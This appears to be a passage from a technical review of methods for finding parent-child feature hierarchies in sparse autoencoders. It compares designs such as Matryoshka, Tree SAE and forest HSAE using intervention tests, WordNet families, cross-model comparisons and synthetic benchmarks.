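The forest HSAE also makes this clustering likely by choosing parents by similarity, so the encoder vectors of siblings all resemble that of their parent. If two children each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their parent, their similarity to each other must be at least

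$$2 \times 0.8^2 - 1 = 0.28,$$

while two random directions in a large space have a similarity near zero. Siblings would therefore respond to similar inputs whatever their parent stood for. A fairer comparison would use pairs of features that are just as similar but have different parents.

Luo and colleagues also found that top-level features with several children scored 2.49% higher on automated interpretability than those with only one. This may help researchers pick out clear features, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the links between those features and their children. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatches between parents and children come from their method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

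### The same test on a random network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a hierarchy that also appears there can't be evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this control to individual features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used that description to judge which tokens activated the feature.

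In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction was also similar in many cases. The gap was wider in smaller models, and Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Scores fell to around chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. Apparently, if a random network treats the same token consistently, an SAE can find features in it that a language model can describe.

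However, the features differed in how abstract they were. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer. In random models, it stayed low because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since any one word is rare, and that a random network preserves or even increases this sparsity.

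They didn't build hierarchies, but their result suggests that specific features such as "comma" could still appear after randomisation, while a parent that covers commas, question marks and full stops should be much harder to find. We would then learn little about the model from the children, even those with good interpretability scores, and more from the parents.

The choice of random network matters too. Heap and colleagues randomised some models completely and kept the trained token embeddings in others. These are the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, and similar words already have similar ones. Building the hierarchy on all three networks would help to locate the source of a link:

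| Where the link appears | Likely source |
|---|---|
| In the trained network only | What the later layers have learned |
| Also with random weights but trained embeddings | The token embeddings |
| Also in a fully random network | The text, or the SAE and the rule for finding links |

This comparison concerns representations. A link that appears only in the trained network could still have no effect on the output.

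### WordNet families in Pythia-160m

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an SAE's decoder directions reflect families of words in WordNet, such as "fruit" with the members "apple", "banana" and "pear". They used public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m. From the model's activations, they estimated one shared direction for each family and one for each of its $K$ members. They then measured how well the SAE's decoder directions matched each of these and calculated

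$$\mathrm{gap}(F) = s_{\text{parent}}(F) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{\text{child},j}(F).$$

A large gap means the SAE captures what a family's members share better than it captures the individual members. Families with a higher HiPACE threshold for merging children into their parent should have a smaller gap. Zhang and colleagues controlled for family size because it affects both the threshold and the gap.

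They chose their measures using 50 families and fixed them before testing new families. At layer 6, the shared direction was the average of a family's activations. At layer 11, it was the direction along which the activations varied most.

| | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on the first 50 families | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| Held-out families that passed the filters | 75 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
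| Correlation on held-out families | −0.605 | −0.914 |
| Comparison with shuffled siblings | p = 0.002 | p = 0.002 |

For the last row, Zhang and colleagues replaced the members of each family with members of other families and recalculated the correlation, repeating this 500 times. No shuffled set gave a correlation as strong as the real one, so p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles. The test can reject a measure, as it did for the average at layer 11 (p = 0.108). The effect was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

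This is much better evidence about representations than a plot, because the families come from outside the SAE and the held-out words were not used to choose the measure. But after controlling for family size, the predicted threshold varies mainly with how much the family's members differ. The result is therefore essentially that the SAE favours the shared direction less in more varied families.

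Random groups of words also differ from real families in ways other than meaning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the shuffled groups jointly for token frequency, word similarity, depth in WordNet or decoder vector length. They also started from WordNet and looked for matching directions, so they did not test links recovered from an SAE.

### Equal effects from parent and child directions

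Zhang and colleagues then intervened in the model. At layer 6, they added a family's parent direction to the activations and measured the change in the logit for the parent category compared with alternatives. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They repeated this with a child direction and several controls:

| Intervention | Median change |
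|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Add a random perpendicular direction | −0.0009 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The direction matters, since a random push of the same kind did almost nothing in the controls. But the effect was small, as a change of 0.0523 raised the odds of the parent category over an alternative by only about 5%. Removing the parent direction had only a sixth of the effect of adding it, so the evidence that the model depends on this direction is weaker than the evidence that it responds to it.

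The equal effects of parent and child are the main obstacle to calling this a parent feature. In the geometry behind the HiPACE threshold, a child's direction is $v + \alpha r$, where $v$ is the parent's direction and $r$ is specific to the child, so adding a child also adds some of $v$. If $\alpha^2$ is 0.5, the child's direction, rescaled to length one, contains 82% as much of $v$ as the parent's direction does. A model with a separate parent component would give similar effects for both, but so would a model that has only "apple", "banana" and "pear", whose average a researcher labels "fruit". Medians that agree to four decimal places might even mean that the parent and child directions were nearly identical in many families.

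The evidence therefore supports a family subspace, the set of all directions that mix $v$ with the child-specific parts. Some direction in that subspace affects the output, but the experiment can't identify which one. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest making the parent and child directions perpendicular to separate them. If $v$ is a distinct parent component, adding only $r$ for "banana" should favour "banana" over "apple" and leave "fruit" unchanged.

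Zhang and colleagues also summed the activations for one to four members of a family and found that the parent direction's activation rose with the number of members, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.96. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if the members share any component, adding more of them will increase that component.

### The preregistered measure

Before using the gap, Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a different measure, meaning that they fixed it and the criterion for success in advance. For each family, they recorded which SAE feature was most active on each member and calculated the share of members that had the family's most common top feature. A high share would suggest that the members had merged into one feature. The criterion was a correlation of −0.6 or lower between this share and the threshold, but the correlation was +0.41.

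Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to family size. In a family of K members, the share with the most common top feature can't fall below 1/K, even if every member has a different top feature. That minimum is 25% for a family of four and 10% for a family of ten. The predicted threshold, $\alpha^2 K/(K-1)$, is also higher for smaller families, so the share and the threshold rise together even if no features merge. When they subtracted the minimum, the correlations fell to nearly zero, which removed the contrary result but didn't produce the predicted one.

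A replication on the larger model Pythia-410m also failed, with a correlation of +0.49. The reason is unclear, because the paper reports that controlling for family size changed the correlation by at most 0.05, but also that it eliminated the effect.

Zhang and colleagues report that they developed the gap after the first measure had failed. They fixed the new measure before the held-out test, which protects against choosing one that happened to fit the first 50 families. But the gap concerns which directions the SAE has learned. Reading a hierarchy from activations depends on which features activate on actual words, which is what the failed measure tested.

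### What suppressing a parent or a child should do

Testing a single link between a parent and a child feature can be more specific. Suppressing the parent should lower the model's scores for all the parent's children, while suppressing one child should lower that child's score without changing its siblings' scores.

In the earlier example of dogs, a text about a poodle had the vector (3, 2, 0), with coordinates for what all dogs share, for poodles and for beagles. Suppose the model calculates its score for the word "poodle" by adding the first two coordinates, and for "beagle" by adding the first and third. The scores on this text are then 5 and 3. The table shows how they change when we suppress each feature, depending on what the link really is:

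| What the link really is | Suppress parent: "poodle" | Suppress parent: "beagle" | Suppress child: "poodle" | Suppress child: "beagle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General parent plus specific child | −3 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Hard absorption, with a silent parent | 0 | 0 | −5 | −3 |
| Two copies of "poodle" | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A parent that only co-occurs, such as "leash" | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Only the first row has the expected pattern. Activation coverage would be perfect in the first and third rows and could be high in the fourth, so an intervention can distinguish links that look the same when we only count activations. A researcher would have to repeat the test on texts about beagles, because a parent can be active for one child but not for another.

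The test should measure changes in words' scores rather than their probabilities. Probabilities add up to one, so making "poodle" less likely makes every other word more likely, including "beagle". The test also needs unrelated words as a control. If suppressing "dog" lowers the scores for "violin" and "carbon" as much as those for "poodle" and "beagle", it has damaged the model in general.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of SAEs on artificial data, offers a simple way to express this.

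The study measures specificity by dividing the drop in the intended output by the average change in all the others. For a parent feature, the outputs for all its children would have to count as intended, or a good parent would seem unspecific. According to the study, a feature's decoder direction can also be exactly right while the encoder never activates the feature when the concept is present, in which case suppressing it changes nothing.

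The simplest way to suppress a feature is to subtract its contribution from the model's activation vector and run the later layers on the result. This leaves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct unchanged. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, did this in networks that solve physics equations and compared the chosen features with matched random ones. Suppressing one feature may have little effect if the concept is spread over several. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* therefore allows a group of up to eight features when it looks for a replacement in another SAE.

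The predictions must suit the SAE's design. In the forest HSAE, each child at the fine level describes the whole dog, so suppressing "poodle" should lower "beagle" too, as in the second row. A better test for this design is whether removing the parent from the coarse level has the same effect as removing all its children from the fine level.

### Days of the week in GPT-2

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, ran a test much like this on groups of neurons instead of SAE features. Their method splits a layer's neuron activations into features, each a small set of neurons that are active together. The seven features for the days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other days.

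Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the shared neurons or those belonging to one day. The changes in the logits were:

| Neurons amplified | Change for the day itself | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | – |
| Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
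| Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The core acts like a parent, since it raises all seven days by similar amounts. Each day's neurons raise that day, and they lower the other days in 40 of 42 cases, except that Thursday's neurons raise Wednesday slightly and Saturday's raise Sunday. Tuesday's neurons work mainly by lowering the other days. This differs from the first row of the dog example, where siblings don't affect each other.

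This is direct evidence about computation, and it separates parent from child, which the experiment on WordNet families could not do. However, Shafran and colleagues defined the core as the neurons that all seven features share, so the parent was part of its children by definition. The figures also cover only words for days, so they don't show whether the core raises unrelated words too.

Shafran and colleagues argue that feature splitting in SAEs may reflect this way of combining neurons rather than just being a by-product of training. The weekday example makes this plausible for one family of concepts, but an SAE could still split other concepts in ways the model does not.

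### Supervised features as a benchmark

If a link fails an intervention test, the SAE may be flawed, or the model may not have the assumed hierarchy. Features that researchers build from labelled examples can help distinguish these two explanations. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used such features as a benchmark for SAEs on one task, in which GPT-2 Small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary".

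Earlier research had identified three attributes that the model uses here: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and their order. For each value of an attribute, Makelov and colleagues took the average activation over prompts with that value and subtracted the average over all prompts. They then ran three tests on these supervised features and on SAEs:

1. **Sufficiency.** Replace the activations with their reconstruction and check whether the model still prefers the right name.
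2. **Necessity.** Remove the reconstruction, keep only what it misses, and check whether the preference disappears.
3. **Control.** Change one attribute, such as the name "Mary", by swapping features, and check whether the model gives the same answer as it would for a prompt with the new name.

SAEs with a sparsity penalty did well on the first two tests when trained on task data but badly when trained on general text. They were much worse than the supervised features at control. TopK SAEs trained on task data came close to the supervised features. An SAE whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse, so the learned directions matter.

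An SAE could pass the control test without separating the attributes. As in the "blue square" problem, it could have one feature for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, and change "Mary" by replacing its entire description of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The three attributes don't form a hierarchy, but the method could extend to one. With $a$ for the activation vector, the supervised parent and child would be

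$$u_{\text{dog}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{dog}] - \mathbb{E}[a], \qquad u_{\text{poodle}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{poodle}] - \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{dog}].$$

In the earlier example with equally common poodles and beagles, the average dog is (3, 1, 1), so $u_{\text{poodle}}$ is (0, 1, −1). Adding it raises the score for "poodle" by 1 and lowers the score for "beagle" by 1. Adding a child feature defined by its difference from the family average lowers its siblings' scores, much as the weekday neurons did. A hierarchy test should therefore not require siblings' scores to stay unchanged.

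If the supervised features show the expected pattern and the SAE's features don't, the SAE is at fault. If neither set does, the model may not use that hierarchy, or the labelled examples may be poor. Makelov and colleagues point out that this kind of benchmark depends on the attributes researchers impose, and that finding good ones takes work for every task. For dogs and poodles, researchers would first have to establish which categories the model uses when it writes about dogs.

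## How the choice of measurement changes which method looks best

Interventions and supervised features take a lot of work for each concept, so researchers who compare whole SAE designs use scores that take less work, based mostly on activations and similarity. Grandien and colleagues scored six designs on images, while Cao and colleagues and Luo and colleagues each compared their own new design with alternatives on text. The top-ranked design depends on the score, and sometimes on how the researchers built the hierarchy before scoring it.

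### Six designs on images

Grandien and colleagues trained a plain TopK SAE, both Matryoshka SAEs, EWG-SAE, H-SAE and the matching-pursuit SAE. Each had 6,144 features (6,137 for H-SAE), with 64 active per input. They trained each with three seeds on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. CLIP and DINOv2 gave one vector per image. For Gemma 4, they used 280 vectors per image, one for each patch, and no text.

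H-SAE comes with its own links. For the other designs, they used the 90% rule, a method from Wittenmayer and colleagues that links $p$ to $c$ if this share reaches 0.9:

$$C(p, c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\, f_p(x) > 0} f_c(x)}{\sum_{x} f_c(x)} .$$

They then removed small groups and any feature with more children than the limit, which is about 307 for these SAEs. They removed redundant links only after that. The order matters because a feature such as "animal" still has direct links to most of its grandchildren when the method counts its children, so it could exceed the limit just by being very general.

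The results for CLIP were:

| Design | Variation explained | Features in the graph | Features at the third level or deeper | Average monosemanticity score | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 89.0% | 2,120 | 80 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| EWG-SAE | 86.4% | 974 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Nested-dictionary Matryoshka | 89.3% | 1,012 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Nested-sparsity Matryoshka | 88.8% | 3,341 | 1,147 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
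| H-SAE | 88.6% | 6,137 | 0 | Near random | 0.08 |
| Matching-pursuit | 93.9% | 0 | – | – | – |

The monosemanticity scores cover only features in the graph. Random images would score about 0.4. The cophenetic correlation, adapted from research on clustering, measures whether similar features share a parent or a close ancestor.

The plain TopK SAE is competitive even though it isn't trained to learn a hierarchy. Its graph has the highest average monosemanticity score, and it also does well on abstractness and sibling similarity. EWG-SAE is no real improvement on it and often scores slightly worse.

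The nested-dictionary SAE's ranking depends heavily on which score is used. It has the lowest monosemanticity score in the table, and its children are no more reliably specific than chance would predict. But it has the second-highest cophenetic correlation, ahead of the plain TopK SAE. Similar features tend to share a parent, but the parents aren't clearly more general than their children.

The matching-pursuit SAE reconstructs CLIP's activations best, even though its graph is empty. H-SAE has the largest graph, but its child features are noisy, so its abstractness score is near zero.

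On CLIP, only the nested-sparsity SAE has a substantial share of its graph at the third level or deeper, 34% compared with 4% for the plain TopK SAE. The gap is smaller on Gemma 4 (20% compared with 3%) and much smaller on DINOv2 (16% compared with 12%).

The shape of the graphs also depends on the model. The plain TopK SAE has 225 parents averaging 13 children each on CLIP, but only 25 parents averaging 58 children each on Gemma 4. The matching-pursuit SAE produced a graph for two of the three seeds on Gemma 4, and each graph had a single parent.

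Even the ranking on reconstruction depends on the model and the measure. EWG-SAE explains the least variation on CLIP and DINOv2 but the second most on Gemma 4. H-SAE explains the least on Gemma 4, at 78.3%, yet its reconstructions have the highest cosine similarity to the original activations, at 0.945 compared with 0.924 for the matching-pursuit SAE. Both measures rank the other five designs in the same order, so H-SAE's result may come from a difference in preprocessing or from an error.

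### One set of settings per design

The size of each graph on CLIP varied little between seeds, so chance in training doesn't explain the large differences between designs. But each design had only one set of settings, and some of those settings could have affected the outcome.

Grandien and colleagues gave the first group of the nested-dictionary SAE 96 features, fewer than any SAE in which Chanin and colleagues measured hedging. The parents in that group therefore probably mix several concepts, which would make a clear step from general to specific hard to find. The step might be clearer with larger groups.

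The version of H-SAE in this comparison used 16 dimensions for the 16 children of each parent, while the original by Muchane and colleagues used four. The children's poor quality might therefore be partly due to the lack of the original's small shared subspace.

Some of the nested-sparsity SAE's success could come from training at lower sparsity rather than from nesting. It learned to reconstruct each input from 64 features, then from 128, 256 and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss for 64 features had a weight of 8 out of a total of 36, so 78% of the weight went to less sparse reconstructions. Absorption is worse in sparser SAEs, so this weighting may have reduced it. One could test this explanation by training a plain TopK SAE with 256 active features and keeping only the top 64 when building the graph.

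### Scoring links on the property that selected them

The rule for finding links measures almost the same thing as the implication score, except that it gives more weight to inputs where the child feature activates strongly. Grandien and colleagues built the graphs on one set of images and scored them on another, so links that passed by luck should score lower the second time. But this doesn't remove the circularity, because the rule has already discarded every pair with low coverage.

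Suppose two SAEs each contain 4,000 true parent-child pairs. In the first, 3,000 pairs reach the threshold. In the second, hard absorption leaves only 400. If the average implication among the remaining links is 0.95 in both, the two SAEs get the same score, although the second has lost 90% of its hierarchy. We could detect this loss by counting links, but only because we know how many true pairs there are in this example, which nobody knows for a real SAE.

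The matching-pursuit SAE is an extreme case because it has no links to average on CLIP, so it gets no implication score rather than a bad one. H-SAE's high score comes from its architecture.

Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their rule controls for implication. Dominance, refinement and conditional correlation are more informative because the rule doesn't select for them directly, but they are still measured only on the links the rule kept. This makes the plain TopK SAE's low dominance stronger evidence of soft absorption than it might seem, because parents were often weaker than their children even after the rule had removed the worst pairs.

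The abstractness score probably also depends partly on the rule. A feature that covers 90% of another's activation is usually active on more inputs, and more varied ones. That lowers its monosemanticity score, so the rule tends to select parents that will pass the abstractness test. Passing isn't guaranteed, though, because the nested-dictionary SAE's links came from the same rule and still scored near random.

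### A different threshold or clean-up

Grandien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 as a compromise, because raising the threshold makes the links more consistent but the graph smaller. The matching-pursuit SAE's graph on CLIP was extremely small even at very low thresholds, so the choice of 0.9 doesn't explain its size.

Lowering the threshold can also remove parents, because the clean-up deletes any parent with more than about 307 children, along with all its links. Every pair that passes at 0.9 also passes at 0.8, so a parent with 250 children at 0.9 might have 320 at 0.8 and be deleted. The limit therefore has to change with the threshold, or a looser rule could remove the most general concepts.

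The clean-up steps affect some designs more than others. Removing features with too many children mainly affects the plain TopK SAE, and removing small groups mainly affects the TopK SAE and EWG-SAE. Without either step, the graphs are larger but their features are less coherent. Removing redundant links changes only the nested-sparsity SAE's graph and leaves its scores almost the same. The main differences between the designs remained whichever step the researchers left out.

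### Masked cosine similarity

Researchers can also choose links by masked cosine similarity, which in its original form is

$$M(p, c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)\, f_c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x:\, f_c(x) > 0} f_p(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x} f_c(x)^2}} .$$

If every activation is either 0 or 1, $M$ is the square root of the parent's coverage. A parent that covers 81% of its child's inputs then scores 0.9, so the same threshold is more lenient for $M$ than for $C$.

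The difference is larger when activations vary in strength. Suppose "poodle" is active at 10 on 20 photographs of poodles. "Dog" is active at 10 on one of them and at 1 on nine photographs of other breeds. With "poodle" as the parent of "dog", the similarity is

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{10 \times \sqrt{10^2 + 9}} \approx 0.96,$$

because the one strong activation outweighs the nine weak ones. With "dog" as the parent of "poodle", it is only 0.22. A threshold of 0.9 would accept only the reversed link. The rule based on $C$ would reject both, since "poodle" covers 53% of the activation of "dog", and "dog" covers 5% of the activation of "poodle".

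Grandien and colleagues rebuilt their CLIP graphs with masked cosine similarity. Implication fell substantially, as expected, and so did dominance and conditional correlation. The average monosemanticity scores changed too:

| Design | Links from co-activation | Links from masked cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 0.616 | 0.564 |
| Nested-sparsity Matryoshka | 0.598 | 0.567 |
| EWG-SAE | 0.530 | 0.501 |
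| Nested-dictionary Matryoshka | 0.455 | 0.441 |
| Matching-pursuit | No graph | 0.472 |

The plain TopK SAE scores highest with the original links, but with the new ones the nested-sparsity SAE matches it or scores very slightly higher. The matching-pursuit SAE now has a graph of about 500 features and scores higher than the nested-dictionary SAE. With either set of links, the plain TopK and nested-sparsity SAEs score well above the rest.

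This matching-pursuit graph scored only 0.03 on abstractness, which is so far below chance that many of its links may point the wrong way, as in the poodle example. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the graph has no semantic meaning. They may be right, since its features are barely more coherent than random images, but they could also test the graph with every link reversed.

### Tree SAE on GPT-2

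Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAE with a plain TopK SAE, the nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE and the matching-pursuit SAE. They trained each type at four levels of sparsity, with an L0 of 32 to 80. Every SAE had 24,576 features and was trained on activations from layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, using 500 million tokens of text. The Tree SAEs had two or four layers, and the Matryoshka SAEs had a matching number of groups, with about the same number of active features in each.

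| Measure | Result on GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Matching-pursuit best, then Tree SAE |
| Absorption and splitting | Tree SAE and Matryoshka similar, plain TopK worse, matching-pursuit worst |
| Composition (similarity of each feature to its nearest neighbour) | Matryoshka slightly better than Tree SAE, the others much worse |
| Interpretability | Tree SAE and Matryoshka similar, matching-pursuit worst |
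| Valid parent-child pairs | Tree SAE clearly best |

The last row shows the results of the top-five probe test that Cao and colleagues introduced. They applied it to the children of 100 parents from the more active half of each SAE's features.

Tree SAE's multi-level loss pushes it towards passing this test, while the other SAEs have no explicit links during training. The result still confirms that the loss works as intended. Tree SAE did only about as well as the Matryoshka SAE on earlier researchers' measures of absorption, splitting and composition.

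The method the researchers used to find child features could also favour Tree SAE. They chose the presence-only version of masked cosine similarity because it had worked best, but they had compared the versions only on Tree SAEs. Another version might have worked better for the Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAE.

However, Tree SAE also came first when Cao and colleagues ignored its built-in links and found children by masked cosine similarity, as they did for the other designs, so its advantage doesn't depend on a ready-made list of parents. The built-in links passed slightly more often than the recovered ones, which suggests they contain some extra information.

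The researchers repeated the comparison with the Matryoshka SAE at about 6,000 and 49,000 features. Tree SAE was better on absorption, splitting and composition at the smaller size and similar at the larger, and it found more valid pairs overall. But some of its built-in links still failed the reconstruction condition, and it had more features that never activated than the other designs. Halfway through training, they attached any features that were still inactive to the imaginary root, where they could activate freely. This reduced the number of unused features but left those features without a real parent.

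### Forest HSAE on Gemma 2 2B

Luo and colleagues compared the forest HSAE only with a hierarchy from separately trained SAEs of the same four sizes. All the SAEs used activations from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and had an L0 of about 50. The forest HSAE scored better on all four hierarchy measures, but this doesn't show whether it is better than a Matryoshka SAE or H-SAE. Three of the measures also give higher scores for the joint activation that its training encourages.

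On established benchmarks, the results were much closer. The table counts the dictionary sizes, out of four, at which each side scored higher:

| Benchmark | Forest HSAE higher | Equal | Separate SAEs higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorption (higher scores mean less absorption) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Automated interpretability | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| RAVEL: separating different attributes of the same thing | 0 | 1 | 3 |
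| Removing spurious correlations | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Detecting known properties with few features | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The forest HSAE roughly matched ordinary SAEs here, with a clear advantage only on absorption. RAVEL is the most relevant measurement for a hierarchy, since someone might want to change a city's country without changing its language. The forest HSAE never scored higher than ordinary SAEs on it.

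Luo and colleagues also tried several ways of choosing parents, including joint activation and the similarity of encoder or decoder vectors, and found that the choice made little difference. In the other studies, the method of choosing links mattered more. One possible reason is that the forest HSAE uses the links during training, so its features can adapt to the assigned parents, whereas the features of a finished SAE are already fixed when the links are chosen.

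### Why the rankings don't combine

Tree SAE and the forest HSAE each came out ahead on hierarchy measures introduced in their own papers. Grandien and colleagues tested neither, and the three studies share only a few designs:

| Design | Grandien and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nested-dictionary Matryoshka | Yes | Yes | No |
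| Matching-pursuit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nested-sparsity Matryoshka | Yes | No | No |
| H-SAE | Yes | No | No |
| EWG-SAE | Yes | No | No |
| Tree SAE | No | Yes | No |
| Forest HSAE | No | No | Yes |

AG-SAE doesn't appear in any of them. Two studies have three designs in common, and their results agree on the matching-pursuit SAE. It reconstructs activations best on both images and text, but its hierarchies are poor on both. This held even though Grandien and colleagues fixed the number of active features at 64 and Cao and colleagues set only a maximum.

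The results for the nested-dictionary SAE are harder to reconcile. On GPT-2, it was clearly better than the plain TopK SAE on absorption, splitting and composition. On images, its parents and children activated together more consistently than the plain SAE's, but the steps from parent to child were close to random in specificity. Both results could be right, because low absorption doesn't require children to be more specific. But the first group had 96 features on images and either 1,536 or 6,144 on GPT-2, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the settings.

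The split between images and text makes comparisons harder still. A CLIP vector covers a whole picture, which can contain a dog, a leash and a pavement. A GPT-2 vector belongs to one token, although it also carries information from the preceding text. Unrelated concepts may therefore be active together more often on whole images, which would create more false links. Gemma 4's patch vectors should reduce this problem, but they still come from images.

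*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations (2026)* observes that structural measures carry over from language to vision, but that researchers must adapt functional ones to what images show. Among hierarchy measures, implication and dominance need only activations, so the same formulas work for text and images. The usual absorption test uses the first letters of words, and image encoders have no equivalent task. The monosemanticity score depends on image embeddings, so applying it to text would require choosing a text encoder and deciding how much context to give it.

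A shared comparison could start with the activation measures, using one language model and one image model, the same number of active features, and several settings for each design. It would need to test the nested-sparsity SAE on text, which neither Cao and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues did. It would also need to test Tree SAE and the forest HSAE on images.

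## Why no standard has been agreed

Such a comparison would take little work, and Grandien and colleagues have already written down requirements it could use. There are several possible reasons why researchers still have no common standard, and some explain more than others. Nobody knows the correct hierarchy for a real model, some requirements conflict, people want hierarchies for different purposes, and shared benchmarks don't cover links.

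### No correct hierarchy to compare against

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, let alone the links between them. Researchers therefore often compare SAEs with human-made hierarchies, such as WordNet or the ImageNet classes. These two aren't independent checks, because ImageNet's classes come from WordNet.

*Evaluating the Complementarity of Taxonomic Relation Extraction Methods Across Different Languages* (2018), a study of methods that build taxonomies from text, describes two problems with scoring against a reference taxonomy. Flaws in the reference affect the score, and it isn't clear how to score a concept that the reference lacks. Missing concepts are a particular problem for SAEs, because researchers train them in large part to find unexpected features. WordNet has no entry for one such feature, base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

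CLIP's "pool" feature would also count as an error when compared with a human-made reference, even if it described the model well. Makelov and colleagues raise the same problem with earlier benchmarks based on board-game positions and facts.

Agreement with WordNet is better evidence than disagreement. If an SAE's features match WordNet families much better than they match shuffled ones, the match is probably not due to chance. If they don't, the SAE may be poor, or the model may group the concepts differently from WordNet.

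Researchers can also test human categories on the model before using them as a reference. For the task with Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues tried attributes besides the names and their order. One alternative set was more flexible in principle, but the features computed from it were close to those from the original attributes. This suggests that the original attributes suit the model, at least for that task.

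### What synthetic data can settle

Researchers can avoid the problem by generating activations from concepts they have chosen. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this on a much larger scale than the toy examples in most SAE papers. Its standard dataset has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees with three levels below the top, and each concept above the bottom level has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, siblings never occur together, and a child's strength rises with its parent's.

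They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 features each, fewer than the number of concepts, because this is probably also true of SAEs for real models. None recovered the concepts perfectly. The Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries, did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when a concept was present. Simple supervised classifiers scored 0.97, so more accurate detection was possible.

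The matching-pursuit SAE again had the best reconstruction but recovered the concepts poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, it reconstructed better but recovered the concepts even less well, apparently because it was using chance overlaps between concept directions. This may help explain why the same design reconstructs real activations so well but yields such poor hierarchies. The problem would have been hard to discover without knowing the true concepts.

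Their measures score only features, although the data could also be used to score parent-child links. The 4,096 most common concepts all belong to trees, with 3,968 such links among them. If a recovery rule found 3,000 links in an SAE and 2,400 were correct, it would have a precision of 80% and would have found about 60% of the true links. Nobody can calculate the second figure for a real SAE, because the total number of true links is unknown.

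Researchers settle some of the disputed questions in advance when they choose how to generate synthetic data. In *SynthSAEBench*, parent and child directions are nearly perpendicular and their contributions are added together. This suits an additive design like Tree SAE. A forest HSAE, whose fine features each describe the whole concept, would score lower even when it works as intended. Each child also has only one parent, so the data can't show whether a method handles a concept with two parents, such as "blue square".

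The results also depend on the test settings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, about 20 present at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variation but recovered almost none of the concepts. In one version of the data, a plain TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. The Matryoshka SAE, which failed in this test, was the best design in another synthetic test.

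The data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is far more crowded than the data in *SynthSAEBench*, with one active concept for every five dimensions rather than one for every 23. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of concepts, amount of overlap or degree of hierarchy for a language model. They treat their benchmark as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Passing the test would be much weaker evidence about performance on a real model than failing it.

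The lack of a correct answer explains why researchers can't settle which hierarchy is right, but not why they use different measures, since they could still agree to run the same tests on the same synthetic data.

### Which requirements really conflict

Some requirements seem impossible to satisfy together. A standard can't include them all if the conflict is logical, but it can if the conflict comes from current training methods, because better SAEs could satisfy them all.

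The most familiar conflict is between implication and sparsity. In the earlier example, coding that obeyed implication activated 0.7 features on average, while absorption activated 0.5 with equally exact reconstructions. Implication therefore rules out using the fewest features possible, but not sparsity itself. Grandien and colleagues note that implication is a standard assumption in hierarchical sparse coding, an older family of methods.

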